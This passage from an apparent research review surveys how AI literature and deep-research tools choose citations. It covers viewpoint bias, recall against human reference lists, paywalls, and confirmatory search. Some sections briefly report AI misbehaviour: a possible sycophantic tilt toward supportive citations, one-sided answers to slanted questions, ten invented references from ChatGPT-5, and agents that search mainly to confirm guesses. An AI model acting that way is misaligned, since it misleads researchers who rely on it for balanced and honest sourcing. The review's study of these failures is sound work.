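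The evidence on models' own preferences is limited and does not suggest a strong bias. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference by country among recommended scholars, and a pilot by Jinadu and colleagues found that authors' institutions had almost no influence on which paper a model chose. A better test would show models the same abstract with authors from different countries, much as He's study did with men's and women's names.

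## Whether tools cite both sides of a dispute

Viewpoint bias is a tendency to favour sources on one side of a dispute. A tool could show this bias even while citing papers in many languages. A report can describe ten papers accurately and still mislead because all ten are on the same side. Checking each citation against its source would reveal misreported papers, but not that papers on the other side had been left out.

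A reader has to know how the evidence divides to judge whether a list of sources is one-sided. Suppose 15 of the 20 papers on school start times find that later starts improve grades and five find that they don't. If each paper in the first group counts as +1 and each paper in the second as −1, the average is 0.5. A short answer has room for four papers.

| Papers cited for | Papers cited against | Average | Distance from the evidence |
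|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The even split is as far from the evidence as the list with no dissent. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average as its standard for deep-research tools. The standard is imperfect because by default it counts a poor study as much as a good one, and the available papers may themselves favor one side.

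Some disputes are about values, so averaging the results of studies cannot settle them. Whether schools should start later, for example, depends partly on how much parents' working hours matter compared with grades. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It values a range of viewpoints when the range reflects informed disagreement, but argues that factual claims must also be accurate, so a fringe claim should not be included just because it is different.

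### Citations that dispute the cited work

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test on scientific papers. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and masked the sentences that contained citations. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the section heading, the paper's title, conference and year, and the number of works cited, then asked them to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence. This gave them 63,944 passages for comparing a model's sentence with the original. All 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended.

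Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every sentence by whether it supported, disputed or only mentioned the cited work. Its input included the surrounding text but not the titles of the cited works.

Human authors disputed the work they cited 19% of the time, while the six models did so 10.7% to 17.2% of the time. Supporting citations made up 21% of the human authors' citations. Five of the models had a higher share, with GPT-5.1 reaching 41%.

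When an author's sentence disputed a work, the model's sentence also disputed it in only 35% to 51% of cases and supported it in another 13% to 31%. The model changed support to dispute in 4% to 8% of cases.

One of the papers discussed theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, and cited a study which found that language models fail to use this ability when they make decisions. In the same place, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper, which argues that the ability may have emerged in language models spontaneously. A reader of GPT-5.1's version would see only the optimistic side of the dispute.

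Nothing in GPT-5.1's input showed that the authors were about to disagree with anyone, and the model reported low confidence. Missing information like this could explain many of the individual mismatches, but it doesn't easily explain the overall tilt toward supporting citations. A model that always guessed the most common intent, a neutral mention, when it was unsure would write too few supporting citations as well as too few disputing ones, whereas most of the models wrote too many supporting ones.

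Giving GPT-5.1 more information did not increase its share of disputing citations. Liu and colleagues tested it on 600 passages, chosen so that a third of the human citations were disputing. The model's share stayed at 10% to 11% when they gave it the whole paragraph, or the paragraph and the paper's abstract. With live web search, the share was 10.2%, compared with 10.9% without it, while supporting citations rose from 40% to 44%. The researchers suggest that the cause may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to be agreeable, but they did not test this.

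The "disputing" label covers findings that the citing authors reject, but also competing methods and methods they claim to improve on. In one of the study's examples, the citing sentence praises a group of methods for their efficiency but still counts as disputing, apparently because the next sentence describes a limitation. Authors also have a motive to point out rivals' weaknesses, since they need to show that their own work is new. The human rate of 19% therefore reflects citing habits in one field, and a tool that matched it would not necessarily be fair to both sides.

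The rates also combine viewpoint bias with a separate change. A model shows viewpoint bias when it loses a criticism by citing a paper from the other side, as in the theory-of-mind example, but it can also lose a criticism by citing a rival and describing it more kindly.

### A model as the judge

The result could come from using one model to label the output of others, if the judge reads the style of generated text as friendly. Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which found even fewer disputing citations in the models' sentences, at 5% to 10%. Three people also labelled 90 of the human-written sentences. The first judge agreed with the majority of them on 73% of these sentences, and the second on 60%.

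The most useful check covers 77 passages for which the people and both judges labelled the author's sentence and GPT-5.1's replacement.

| Who labelled the sentences | Disputing, author to GPT-5.1 | Supporting, author to GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 26% to 18% | 37% to 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% to 19% | 34% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% to 9% | 22% to 39% |

The two judges and the people all found a shift in the same direction, so it is not an artifact of the judges. But the judges found a fall in disputing citations about twice as large as the people did. The people found a fall of eight percentage points, which is only about six sentences, too few to settle the size of the effect. The rise in supporting citations is better established, because all three rows show an increase of 17 to 22 points.

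### Old rivals and new ones

Human authors dispute newer and less cited work than they support. The works they disputed had about 322 citations and were 2.25 years old, compared with 583 citations and 2.93 years for the works they supported.

The models' bias towards highly cited work (1.3 to 4.5 times the human figure) was much smaller when they cited work to dispute it. It reversed for Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which disputed works with 12% and 22% fewer citations, respectively, than those the human authors disputed.

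Although the models favoured famous works less when citing work to dispute it, they may still have chosen the wrong works. The works they disputed were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the authors chose, a wider gap than for other citations. This is partly because a model cannot recall papers newer than its training data. But when Liu and colleagues counted only works from before 2024, which every model could have learned about, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years wider for disputing citations. A model writing about a dispute may therefore cite an opposing work that the field has already moved past.

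These comparisons include only references that matched a database record, which were 87% of the authors' references and between 40% and 82% of the models'. The pattern held when all six models were compared on the same 12,556 passages, where the author and every model had at least one match, but this check still leaves out the unmatched references. In a sample of 100 unmatched titles from GPT-5.1, about half were garbled versions of real works. If those works were mostly little-known papers, the multiples above are too high, just as garbling made a model look biased in the earlier four-paper example.

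### Fewer citations to colleagues

People may share views with their collaborators, so a tool that looks beyond an author's colleagues could bring in more disagreement. Liu and colleagues linked researchers who had published together between 2015 and 2024 and counted the steps from citing authors to cited ones. Human citations averaged 3.40 steps, and the models' averaged 3.65 to 3.89. Between 7% and 10% of human citations went to the citing authors themselves or their direct co-authors, with the highest share among supporting citations. The models' share was 0.5% to 1.6%.

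However, the models' prompts did not include the authors' names, so the models had no direct way to favour the authors' colleagues. The result therefore applies to tools that have no information about the user, and a tool with access to the user's publications might behave differently. Also, only about a quarter of human citations, and fewer of the models', could be placed in the network.

### One-sided answers from deep-research tools

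For *DeepTRACE* (August 2025), Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues put 168 debate questions to public AI search and deep-research products. The questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public controversies, but each was worded to favour one side. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels.

A model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. The last column below is a rough calculation from the study's averages, which also cover other kinds of question.

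| Deep-research product | One-sided answers | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 124 |
| You.com | 63.1% | 24 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 5 |

Products that gave fewer relevant statements tended to have more one-sided answers, and the definition of "one-sided" could produce much of this pattern. If each relevant statement had a 3% chance of opposing the question, an answer with 24 of them would include at least one opposing statement about half the time, but an answer with five would include one only 14% of the time. An answer containing only neutral statements also counts as one-sided. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Copilot is more biased than GPT-5. GPT-5's rate is harder to dismiss, because its reports were very long and more than half of them apparently contained nothing on one of the two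 sides.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also show what GPT-5's deep-research tool wrote when asked why we should ban bottled water and, separately, why we should not. Each report mostly argued the side that the question implied. The report against a ban claimed that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that one university discarded more plastic bottles after it banned bottled water. Someone who had asked only why we should ban it would have wanted to know both claims.

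A question that begins "why should we" asks for reasons on one side, and a helpful person might give only those. The DeepTRACE test measures how readily a tool accepts a slanted request, and it may reveal little about how the tool handles a neutral one. Whether to ban bottled water is largely a question of policy, so it is fair to expect both sides. But if a question rests on a false premise, a good answer might consist entirely of objections, and DeepTRACE would mark it as one-sided. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not assess whether answers were right.

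The study also classified statements rather than sources, and the two can differ greatly. In Perplexity's deep-research answers, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

### Reversing the slant of a question

Experiments that change only the question give better evidence on the effect of wording. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials from systematic reviews and asked, for instance, whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. A model's two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when it answered the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it answered one positive and one negative question. Changing the slant therefore lowered agreement by 4.2 percentage points, much less than the 23.8% disagreement found when the question stayed the same.

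It barely changed which trials the models cited. The overlap between two answers' citations fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Each review had only about five trials, so the models had little to choose from. But it did change the conclusions they drew from much the same sources, which is closer to misreporting than to viewpoint bias.

A slanted question can do more damage when the model has to find the evidence itself. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, with balanced sets supporting a right answer and a wrong one. In some trials, the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell compared with trials without a suggestion.

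| Model | Correct answers | Search found opposing evidence | Model opened opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The models went wrong at different stages. The two GPT models often never found the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but left many unopened, while MiniMax opened most of them and still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were as resistant as Opus 5, so the problem is not inevitable in models that search.

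The effect in GPT-5.6 Luna may arise because the model tended to put the suggested name into its query, and a keyword search then returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not distinguish this from a deliberate search for confirmation. An embedding search might reduce the effect. The documents were also much shorter than real papers, typically 17 or 18 words. Because one answer is correct here, the model should be judged on whether it finds the evidence that could correct the user, rather than on whether it treats both sides equally.

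On health questions with a known answer, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that models were right most often when the question's wording agreed with the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it contradicted the answer. On political questions, which may have no correct answer, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that loaded terms and assumptions moved models' answers towards the side they favoured. Neither study measured citations.

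### Which evidence models find convincing

A slanted question may also affect which source's answer a model gives, because sources that share the question's slant often share its words. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for each answer and required it to answer yes or no based only on those two paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

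Paragraphs that were closer in meaning to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. The researchers then added a line at the top of the paragraphs saying that the text was about the question, which raised the win rate substantially although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a neutral tone had little effect or lowered the rate.

This result is worrying for literature tools because a careful paper may use technical terms that the question lacks. But the models date from 2023, and newer ones may evaluate evidence better. The questions were also neutral, so the link to slanted wording is an inference.

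Wan and colleagues gave each side one paragraph, however strong its case was, so a model with good judgement should not have split its answers evenly. They also did not establish which answers were right, so the win rates can show what influenced a model's answers but not how often those answers were wrong. Some of the conflicts were not real disputes. On whether coral snakes live in Africa, for example, one page described African species and another described American ones. A tool that cited these pages as opposing sides would report a dispute that doesn't exist.

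The order of search results also affects models' answers. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of results had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first clearly raised the rate of wrong answers for nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

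Xiao and colleagues tested a public deep-research agent on 36 debate questions, scoring documents from −1 (against) to +1 (for). Listing the supporting documents first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the first two documents the agent selected by 0.58. One different choice can change an average of two documents a lot, so the effect would probably be smaller in a longer search.

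On 200 medical questions with up to four documents read, the average change was 0.24. Elsewhere, the paper reports changes of only about 0.04 for the same questions and models. If the smaller figures come from averaging over all the questions before comparing the two orders, much of the 0.24 would be changes in opposite directions that cancel out, rather than a consistent shift towards whatever came first.

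### The political leaning of cited news

Audits of AI search products have mostly examined viewpoint through the political leaning of the news outlets cited. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The outlets cited leaned left for all three companies, and few were low-quality. When users chose between two answers, their choices were not significantly linked to the political leaning of the news sources cited.

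Yang measures an outlet's political leaning by who shares its pages on Twitter. An outlet scores −1 if only registered Democrats share it and +1 if only registered Republicans do, and anything below −0.33 counts as left-leaning. Because the score is based on the audience rather than the article, a factual report on an earthquake gets the same score as an opinion column from the same newspaper.

The choice of cut-off also affects which sources count as left-leaning. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search tended to cite reliable, left-leaning sources when checking political claims. They cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact most often, which scores −0.3 on the same scale and is in the centre by Yang's cut-off.

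The tilt may come from the search engines or the supply of news more than from the models. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that both traditional and AI search engines leaned left on its queries. Yang also cites an audit across 11 countries in which an AI search tool leaned slightly less left than Google News.

The direction also varies. In Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that 57% of an assistant's references to rated news outlets went to those with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the assistant never cited the public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. Only nine outlets were involved, so the absence of one popular outlet could have changed the result considerably.

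Citing equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would be a poor standard for any of these products. If the reliable outlets on a subject lean one way, a tool that chooses reliable sources will lean that way too. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), an audit conducted before major elections, acknowledges that even for neutral queries the expected share for each political group is not obvious. Comparing a tool with ordinary search results avoids choosing an ideal share, but it treats the search engine's leaning as normal. Such a comparison may also cover few of the sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results, and only about a fifth of the websites had a rating.

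These ratings would help little with a dispute about school start times. Papers on both sides could appear in the same journal, so a tool that cited only one side could still look neutral.

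## Audits of deployed literature tools

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose which papers a model could see. A deployed tool finds papers itself, so an audit measures the combined effect of its index, search, ranking and model. This section starts with Ai2 Asta because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has published a record of the papers Asta cites.

### How Asta picks its references

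According to Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, Asta turns a user's question into two searches of Semantic Scholar. One searches about 108 million abstracts by keyword, and the other searches passages of around 500 words from more than 12 million open-access papers by meaning. Together they return up to 20 abstracts and 256 passages. Asta ranks these by word matches and closeness in meaning, then reranks them with a second model and keeps the top 50. It extracts quotations from those 50, groups them by theme and writes a section on each.

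This design probably favours open-access papers. A paywalled paper can enter only through its abstract, so it competes for one of 20 places, while passages from open-access papers compete for 256.

Asta can also cite papers that are cited in the passages it quotes, which gives often-cited papers more chances to appear in its reports. If most papers on school start times mention the same early study, a quotation from any of them could lead Asta to cite that study, even if its search missed it.

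### The same questions, four days apart

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation on 29 October 2025 and repeated them on 2 November. The reports cited an average of 26.2 papers in the first round and 27.3 in the second. (The text of the study gives 22.2 for the first round, but its table lists 262 references in ten reports.)

When Asta answered the same question twice, the references changed much more than their number did. Its first report on whether open-access papers attract more citations cited 38 papers, and only 13 of them appeared in the second. The overlap was much higher for the question about schools of thought in research evaluation, where 21 of 22 papers reappeared. Asta sometimes assigned a question to a different field of study the second time, which may have altered the search, but references also changed when the field stayed the same.

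Asta also shows how many relevant papers it found, but this number did not reliably predict how many it cited. For one question it found 45 and cited 22, while for another it found 30 and cited 40. In each round, five of the ten reports cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect a hidden selection step during the writing. Asta also picks up papers from its quotations, which may partly explain the mismatch because this would add references after the search had ended.

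About 21% of the references had more than 100 citations, and about 11% had none. The median per question ranged from 4 to 62 citations. These medians may be unreliable. The table gives the same ten values for both rounds even though many of the references changed, which suggests a copying error.

Even so, the papers are far less famous than those GPT-4 cited from memory in the experiment on machine-learning papers. The audit shows that a tool with search can cite many little-known papers. It can't show whether Asta favours famous work, because the fields differ between the two studies and the audit has no human reference list for comparison.

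### Five million citations

Ai2 also counts how often Asta cites each paper for users who agree to share their data. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) reports 4.95 million citations to about 2.1 million papers, from 113,292 questions over seven months. About 5,400 of these citations, or 0.11%, went to retracted papers. The page for the public dataset, *Asta AI Citation Logs* (Ai2, 2025), gives the total number of citations as 4 million.

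Atmakuri and colleagues compared Asta's citations with an equal number of randomly sampled citations from papers published in the same months. They ranked the cited papers separately for each source.

| Most-cited papers within each source | Share of Asta's citations | Share of human citations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 7.1% | 18.3% |
| Top 1% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| Top 10% | 36.8% | 49.7% |
| Top 50% | 76.2% | 81.5% |

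Asta spread its citations more evenly than human authors did, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 2,000 or so most-cited papers. The rest of the most-cited tenth received about 30% of Asta's citations and 31% of the human ones. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that human authors routinely cite a few foundational papers whatever their topic, while Asta cites a paper only if it is relevant to the question.

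This result is compatible with the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which every model concentrated its citations on a few papers. Those models wrote about one topic 120 times, whereas Asta's users asked about a wide range of topics.

Citations can also be spread evenly across papers that are all well known. If a tool answers ten unrelated questions by citing the ten most famous papers on each topic, it cites 100 famous papers once each. Atmakuri and colleagues ranked papers by the citations they received during the study, not by their earlier fame, so the table can't show whether Asta favours papers that were already popular. The public data identify each paper, so an outside researcher could check this.

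The comparison leaves out papers that only one of the two sources cited, and papers whose full text Asta can't search. Without the full-text restriction, the gap at the top 1% narrows to 11.7% against 18.7%. Ai2 corrected the whole analysis in November 2026 because the original used far more human citations than Asta citations, which exaggerated the difference. The earlier figures for the top 1%, 9.2% and 30.6%, make Asta's citations look more evenly spread than they are.

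### Fame and relevance in cardiology

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) put four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure to four AI tools and to PubMed, the standard medical database. They worded each question in several ways and kept up to ten results each time. The papers from ChatGPT-5, which could search the web, had a median of 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed.

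Age doesn't explain the gap between ChatGPT-5 and PubMed, since their results were about equally old. But the famous papers may have been the right ones to return. Three specialists who did not know which tool had found which paper rated 90% of ChatGPT-5's results as relevant, the highest share of the five tools. They rated only 20% of Scite's results as relevant, and those were much less famous. However, the specialists may have recognised some landmark trials and rated them generously because they were famous. PubMed is also a weak baseline because its results come from another ranked search, not a list of the right papers.

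### How much the tools miss

A tool can return ten relevant papers and still miss most of the literature, so several independent tests have measured recall against lists that people compiled.

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026), Romanov, Bax and Niederer asked deep-research agents to find the measurements behind a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart protein. The review drew them from 19 papers. Each agent ran five times and could list up to 20 papers per run.

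Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools for every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. An earlier systematic search had found 102 such articles. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate a web browser.

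Di Febo and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with four systematic reviews that included 59 studies in total. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) compared Elicit with four reviews, on vaping, exercise, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, from October 2025, tested ChatGPT's deep-research tool on the dental implant literature.

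| Test | Tool | Share of listed papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Romanov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 39% |
| | Edison, a literature-search agent | 30% |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Codex | 41% |
| | ChatGPT Deep Research | 39% |
| | Gemini Deep Research | 16% |
| | Claude Code | 15% |
| | Claude's web version | 7% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 42% |
| Lau and Golder | Elicit | 40% |
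| Dental implants | ChatGPT Deep Research | 48% |

The best average in the table is 54%, or about ten of 19 papers. The Spanish plume results look especially poor partly because 84 of the 102 articles mention the term only in passing, and an ordinary literature review could omit most of them. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth. Gemini reported 19 further articles without naming them, so its true figure could be higher.

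In the cardiology test, ChatGPT-5 missed 34 of the 59 studies. The specialists had rated 18 of the missed studies as relevant and placed seven among the key references for their topics. ChatGPT-5 also gave 34 other references, of which 12 were relevant and ten were invented. All ten invented references came after the eleventh entry in a list, so asking for a longer list may produce invented references instead of the missing studies.

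Using several tools recovers only some of the articles that a single tool misses. The five tools in the Spanish plume test together found 57 articles, 15 more than Codex alone. In cardiology, 26 of the 59 studies did not appear in the top results of any of the five tools, which included PubMed.

Human searches are incomplete too. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, including four fertility trials that neither of the two main medical databases covered. Speed also matters to a user who wants a first impression of a subject. The dental search took ChatGPT 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers spent 13 and 15 hours.

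The newest models in these audits are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Al Kalbani and colleagues tested in July and August 2026.

### Where Elicit lost 125 studies

In early 2025, Lau and Golder tested Elicit against four reviews that had together included 195 studies. For each question, Elicit kept the 500 highest-ranked papers and then screened them automatically. Lau and Golder recorded enough detail to show where in this process studies were lost.

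| Stage | Studies lost | Studies left, of 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of Semantic Scholar | 15 | 180 |
| Ranking | 76 | 104 |
| Automatic screening | 34 | 70 |

Ranking caused about three-fifths of the losses. Gaps in the index caused an eighth and were the smallest source of loss, as in the Google Scholar study that Tay reports. Paywalls were probably not the main reason for the ranking losses, because 51 of the 76 studies were free to read.

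Screening removed some studies for trivial reasons. One study on breast reconstruction met every criterion but was excluded because it scored 4.8 and Elicit required more than 4.8.

Elicit has since raised its limit. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review that used Elicit in July 2026, reports that Elicit ranked 5,000 records. The higher limit could recover many of the studies that fell outside the top 500, but not those that screening removed. Elicit also lacked the full text of 10 of the 20 papers it proposed for closer reading.

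### Paywalls and blocked websites

Access to an article matters more when an agent has to open it to judge its relevance. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this by running the two coding agents with and without a login to their university library.

| Articles | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 41% | 80% | 15% | 77% |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
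| Published since 2020 | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

The login greatly improved results, both by opening paywalled articles and by letting the agents past websites that had blocked them as robots. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society because the society's website blocked its requests. Codex could use the site and found eight. The society makes its articles free a year after publication, so an agent may be unable to get articles that any human can read for free.

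Access probably matters less in ordinary searches than it did in this test. The agents had to find an exact phrase that often appeared only in the body of an article. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. A search for papers about school start times would depend much less on full text, because the abstract would normally mention the subject.

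Other evidence also suggests that tools favour open-access work. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching* summarises a study by Friesen and Roy (2025) in which five chatbots rarely retrieved paywalled sources. Some tools have this bias by design. OpenScholar, for example, draws its passages from 45 million open-access papers, according to *Eliot*.

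Romanov and colleagues found that 63% of the real papers their agents cited were free to read. The figure was 91% for Edison, which found fewer of the 19 listed papers than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 did. Romanov and colleagues don't say what share of the relevant literature was free to read, so it isn't clear how far any agent's citations departed from that share.

Search may not be the only source of the bias. In Naser's experiment, which used no search, between 77% and 92% of each model's real references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of published work in general. Naser suggests that training text contains more open-access papers. But the experiment covered four fields, so the general figure is a loose baseline, and some of the references probably came from lists that Naser supplied.

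A preference for open-access papers can work against the preference for prestigious journals. In Asta's public data, *PLOS ONE* is the second most-cited source, after the preprint server arXiv, although it was not among the ten journals GPT-4o cited most from memory. The eight most-cited sources are all free to read, but most of them also publish so many papers that they would rank high even without a bias.

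### Older work and books

Tools that rely on what is online tend to miss older work. In the Spanish plume test without the library login, the five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. This was partly because the publisher of the journal *Weather* offers articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which the tools could not search. They found two of the 11 older articles in *Weather* and seven of the 11 in other journals. With the login, Codex found old and new articles about equally often, so much of its bias towards recent work came from lack of access.

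*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) adds that relying on accessible online papers tends to exclude books and book chapters. It calls the result a "bias of ignorance", because a researcher who never sees a work can't notice that it is missing. Reviews in a field such as history, where books matter more, could therefore miss more of the literature than reviews in meteorology do, but none of these recall tests covers the humanities.

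### Leaving out papers that a tool already has

A tool given every relevant paper may still not cite the important ones. Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools all 102 articles and asked each for a critical synthesis.

| Tool | Articles cited, of 102 | In-depth articles cited, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 | 18 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 |
| Codex | 27 | 13 |

Claude Code included all 18 important articles, but did so by citing most of the collection. Codex was more selective and left out five of the 18, four of them from 2020 or later. Codex therefore neglected newer work when writing, even though it had favoured such work when searching without a login. A reader who saw only the finished review could not tell which of these opposite tendencies had shaped it.

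The tools also had trouble telling in-depth articles from passing mentions. They recognised all 18 in-depth articles but also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as in-depth. A report based on those judgements would make the literature on the subject look much larger than it is.

### How much depends on the run

Some agents' results vary so much between runs that a single test is a poor measure of their performance. Over five runs with the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 found 7 to 14 of Romanov and colleagues' 19 papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 and Edison varied much less, with a standard deviation of about half a paper. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each tool once per task, and Di Febo and colleagues submitted each prompt once, so small differences between tools in those tests could easily be due to chance.

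*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions from 2024 in which several librarians gave the same prompts to six chatbots. Most of the chatbots returned largely different citations to different librarians.

Variation between runs could spread citations more widely, since two users who ask the same question may receive different papers. But each user may see only one selection. According to Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), more than half of the people who use Asta's reports return to old ones, while only about 19% submit nearly the same question again. Researchers may therefore keep using the papers that happened to appear in the first report.

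### Searching, or confirming a guess

An agent with a search tool might still think of a likely answer first and search only to confirm it. In a literature tool, this would reintroduce some of the bias of citing from memory.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models' use of search with general web questions that have short answers. Without any tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an established set of hard search questions, at least once in four attempts. For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the search queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time.

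The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer and let the models search what was left. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search. The researchers conclude that models search mainly to confirm their guesses, and do badly when they can't. But dropping an answer that a search fails to support can be sensible. Some of the remaining documents were also chosen to be misleading, which may have led the models to wrong answers.

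Results on a new set of 335 questions suggest more clearly that much of the models' success on BrowseComp came from what they already knew. Each new question depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, so models could hardly know the answers in advance, and without tools they all scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28% to 43%, which was 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp.

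None of these questions asked for a reading list. A query that comes from a model's own knowledge isn't necessarily biased. In the school example, a model that already knew the phrase "bell schedules" could use it to find two papers that the original search missed. The risk is that a model will search for papers it remembers and stop once it has found them. The audits of literature tools did not trace queries in this way, so they can't show how often that happens. Memory was evidently not the main limit in the Spanish plume test, because Claude Code found five times as many articles after the library login.

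## What published papers show

A researcher can ignore a tool's suggestions, check them or paste them straight into a manuscript. Published reference lists show the result of these decisions, and there are enough lists to measure even small changes. But authors rarely state whether they used a language model, and almost never state which references came from it, so most of the studies below infer its use from writing style or from references that don't exist.

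The evidence conflicts. In the best-known study, scientists who started using language models then cited slightly newer and less-cited work. A later study, which shared four authors with the first, found that papers containing invented references disproportionately cited prominent scientists.

### Detecting a language model from an abstract

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

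The researchers compared word frequencies to find out which authors had used a language model. For each archive, they took 2,000 abstracts a month from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. This gave them human and machine-written versions of the same content. Suppose "underscore" appears in one human sentence in a thousand and in 20 machine-written ones. A single "underscore" is weak evidence, but their software combines the evidence from all the words in an abstract to estimate what share of its sentences a model wrote or rewrote. The researchers counted a paper posted after ChatGPT's release as AI-assisted if this estimate was above 10%.

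This method detects help with writing, which may have nothing to do with citations. It counts researchers as adopters if they ask ChatGPT to polish an abstract but find every reference by hand, and it misses those who get references from ChatGPT but write the text themselves. It also counts every co-author of an AI-assisted paper as an adopter, even if only one of them used a model.

Detectors also give different results. On a sample of arXiv papers, the scores correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but at only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another published method, depending on the archive. Detection errors count some users as non-users and some non-users as users, which would usually make a real effect look smaller.

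### Comparing authors with themselves

People who use language models differ from people who don't, so a direct comparison of their reference lists would be misleading. Kusumegi and colleagues instead compared each adopter's references before and after that author's first AI-assisted preprint. They did the same for authors who had no such preprint, giving each a random date between January 2023 and June 2024, and subtracted the change in this control group. These made-up figures show the calculation:

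| Median age of references | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8.0 years | 7.4 years | −0.6 |
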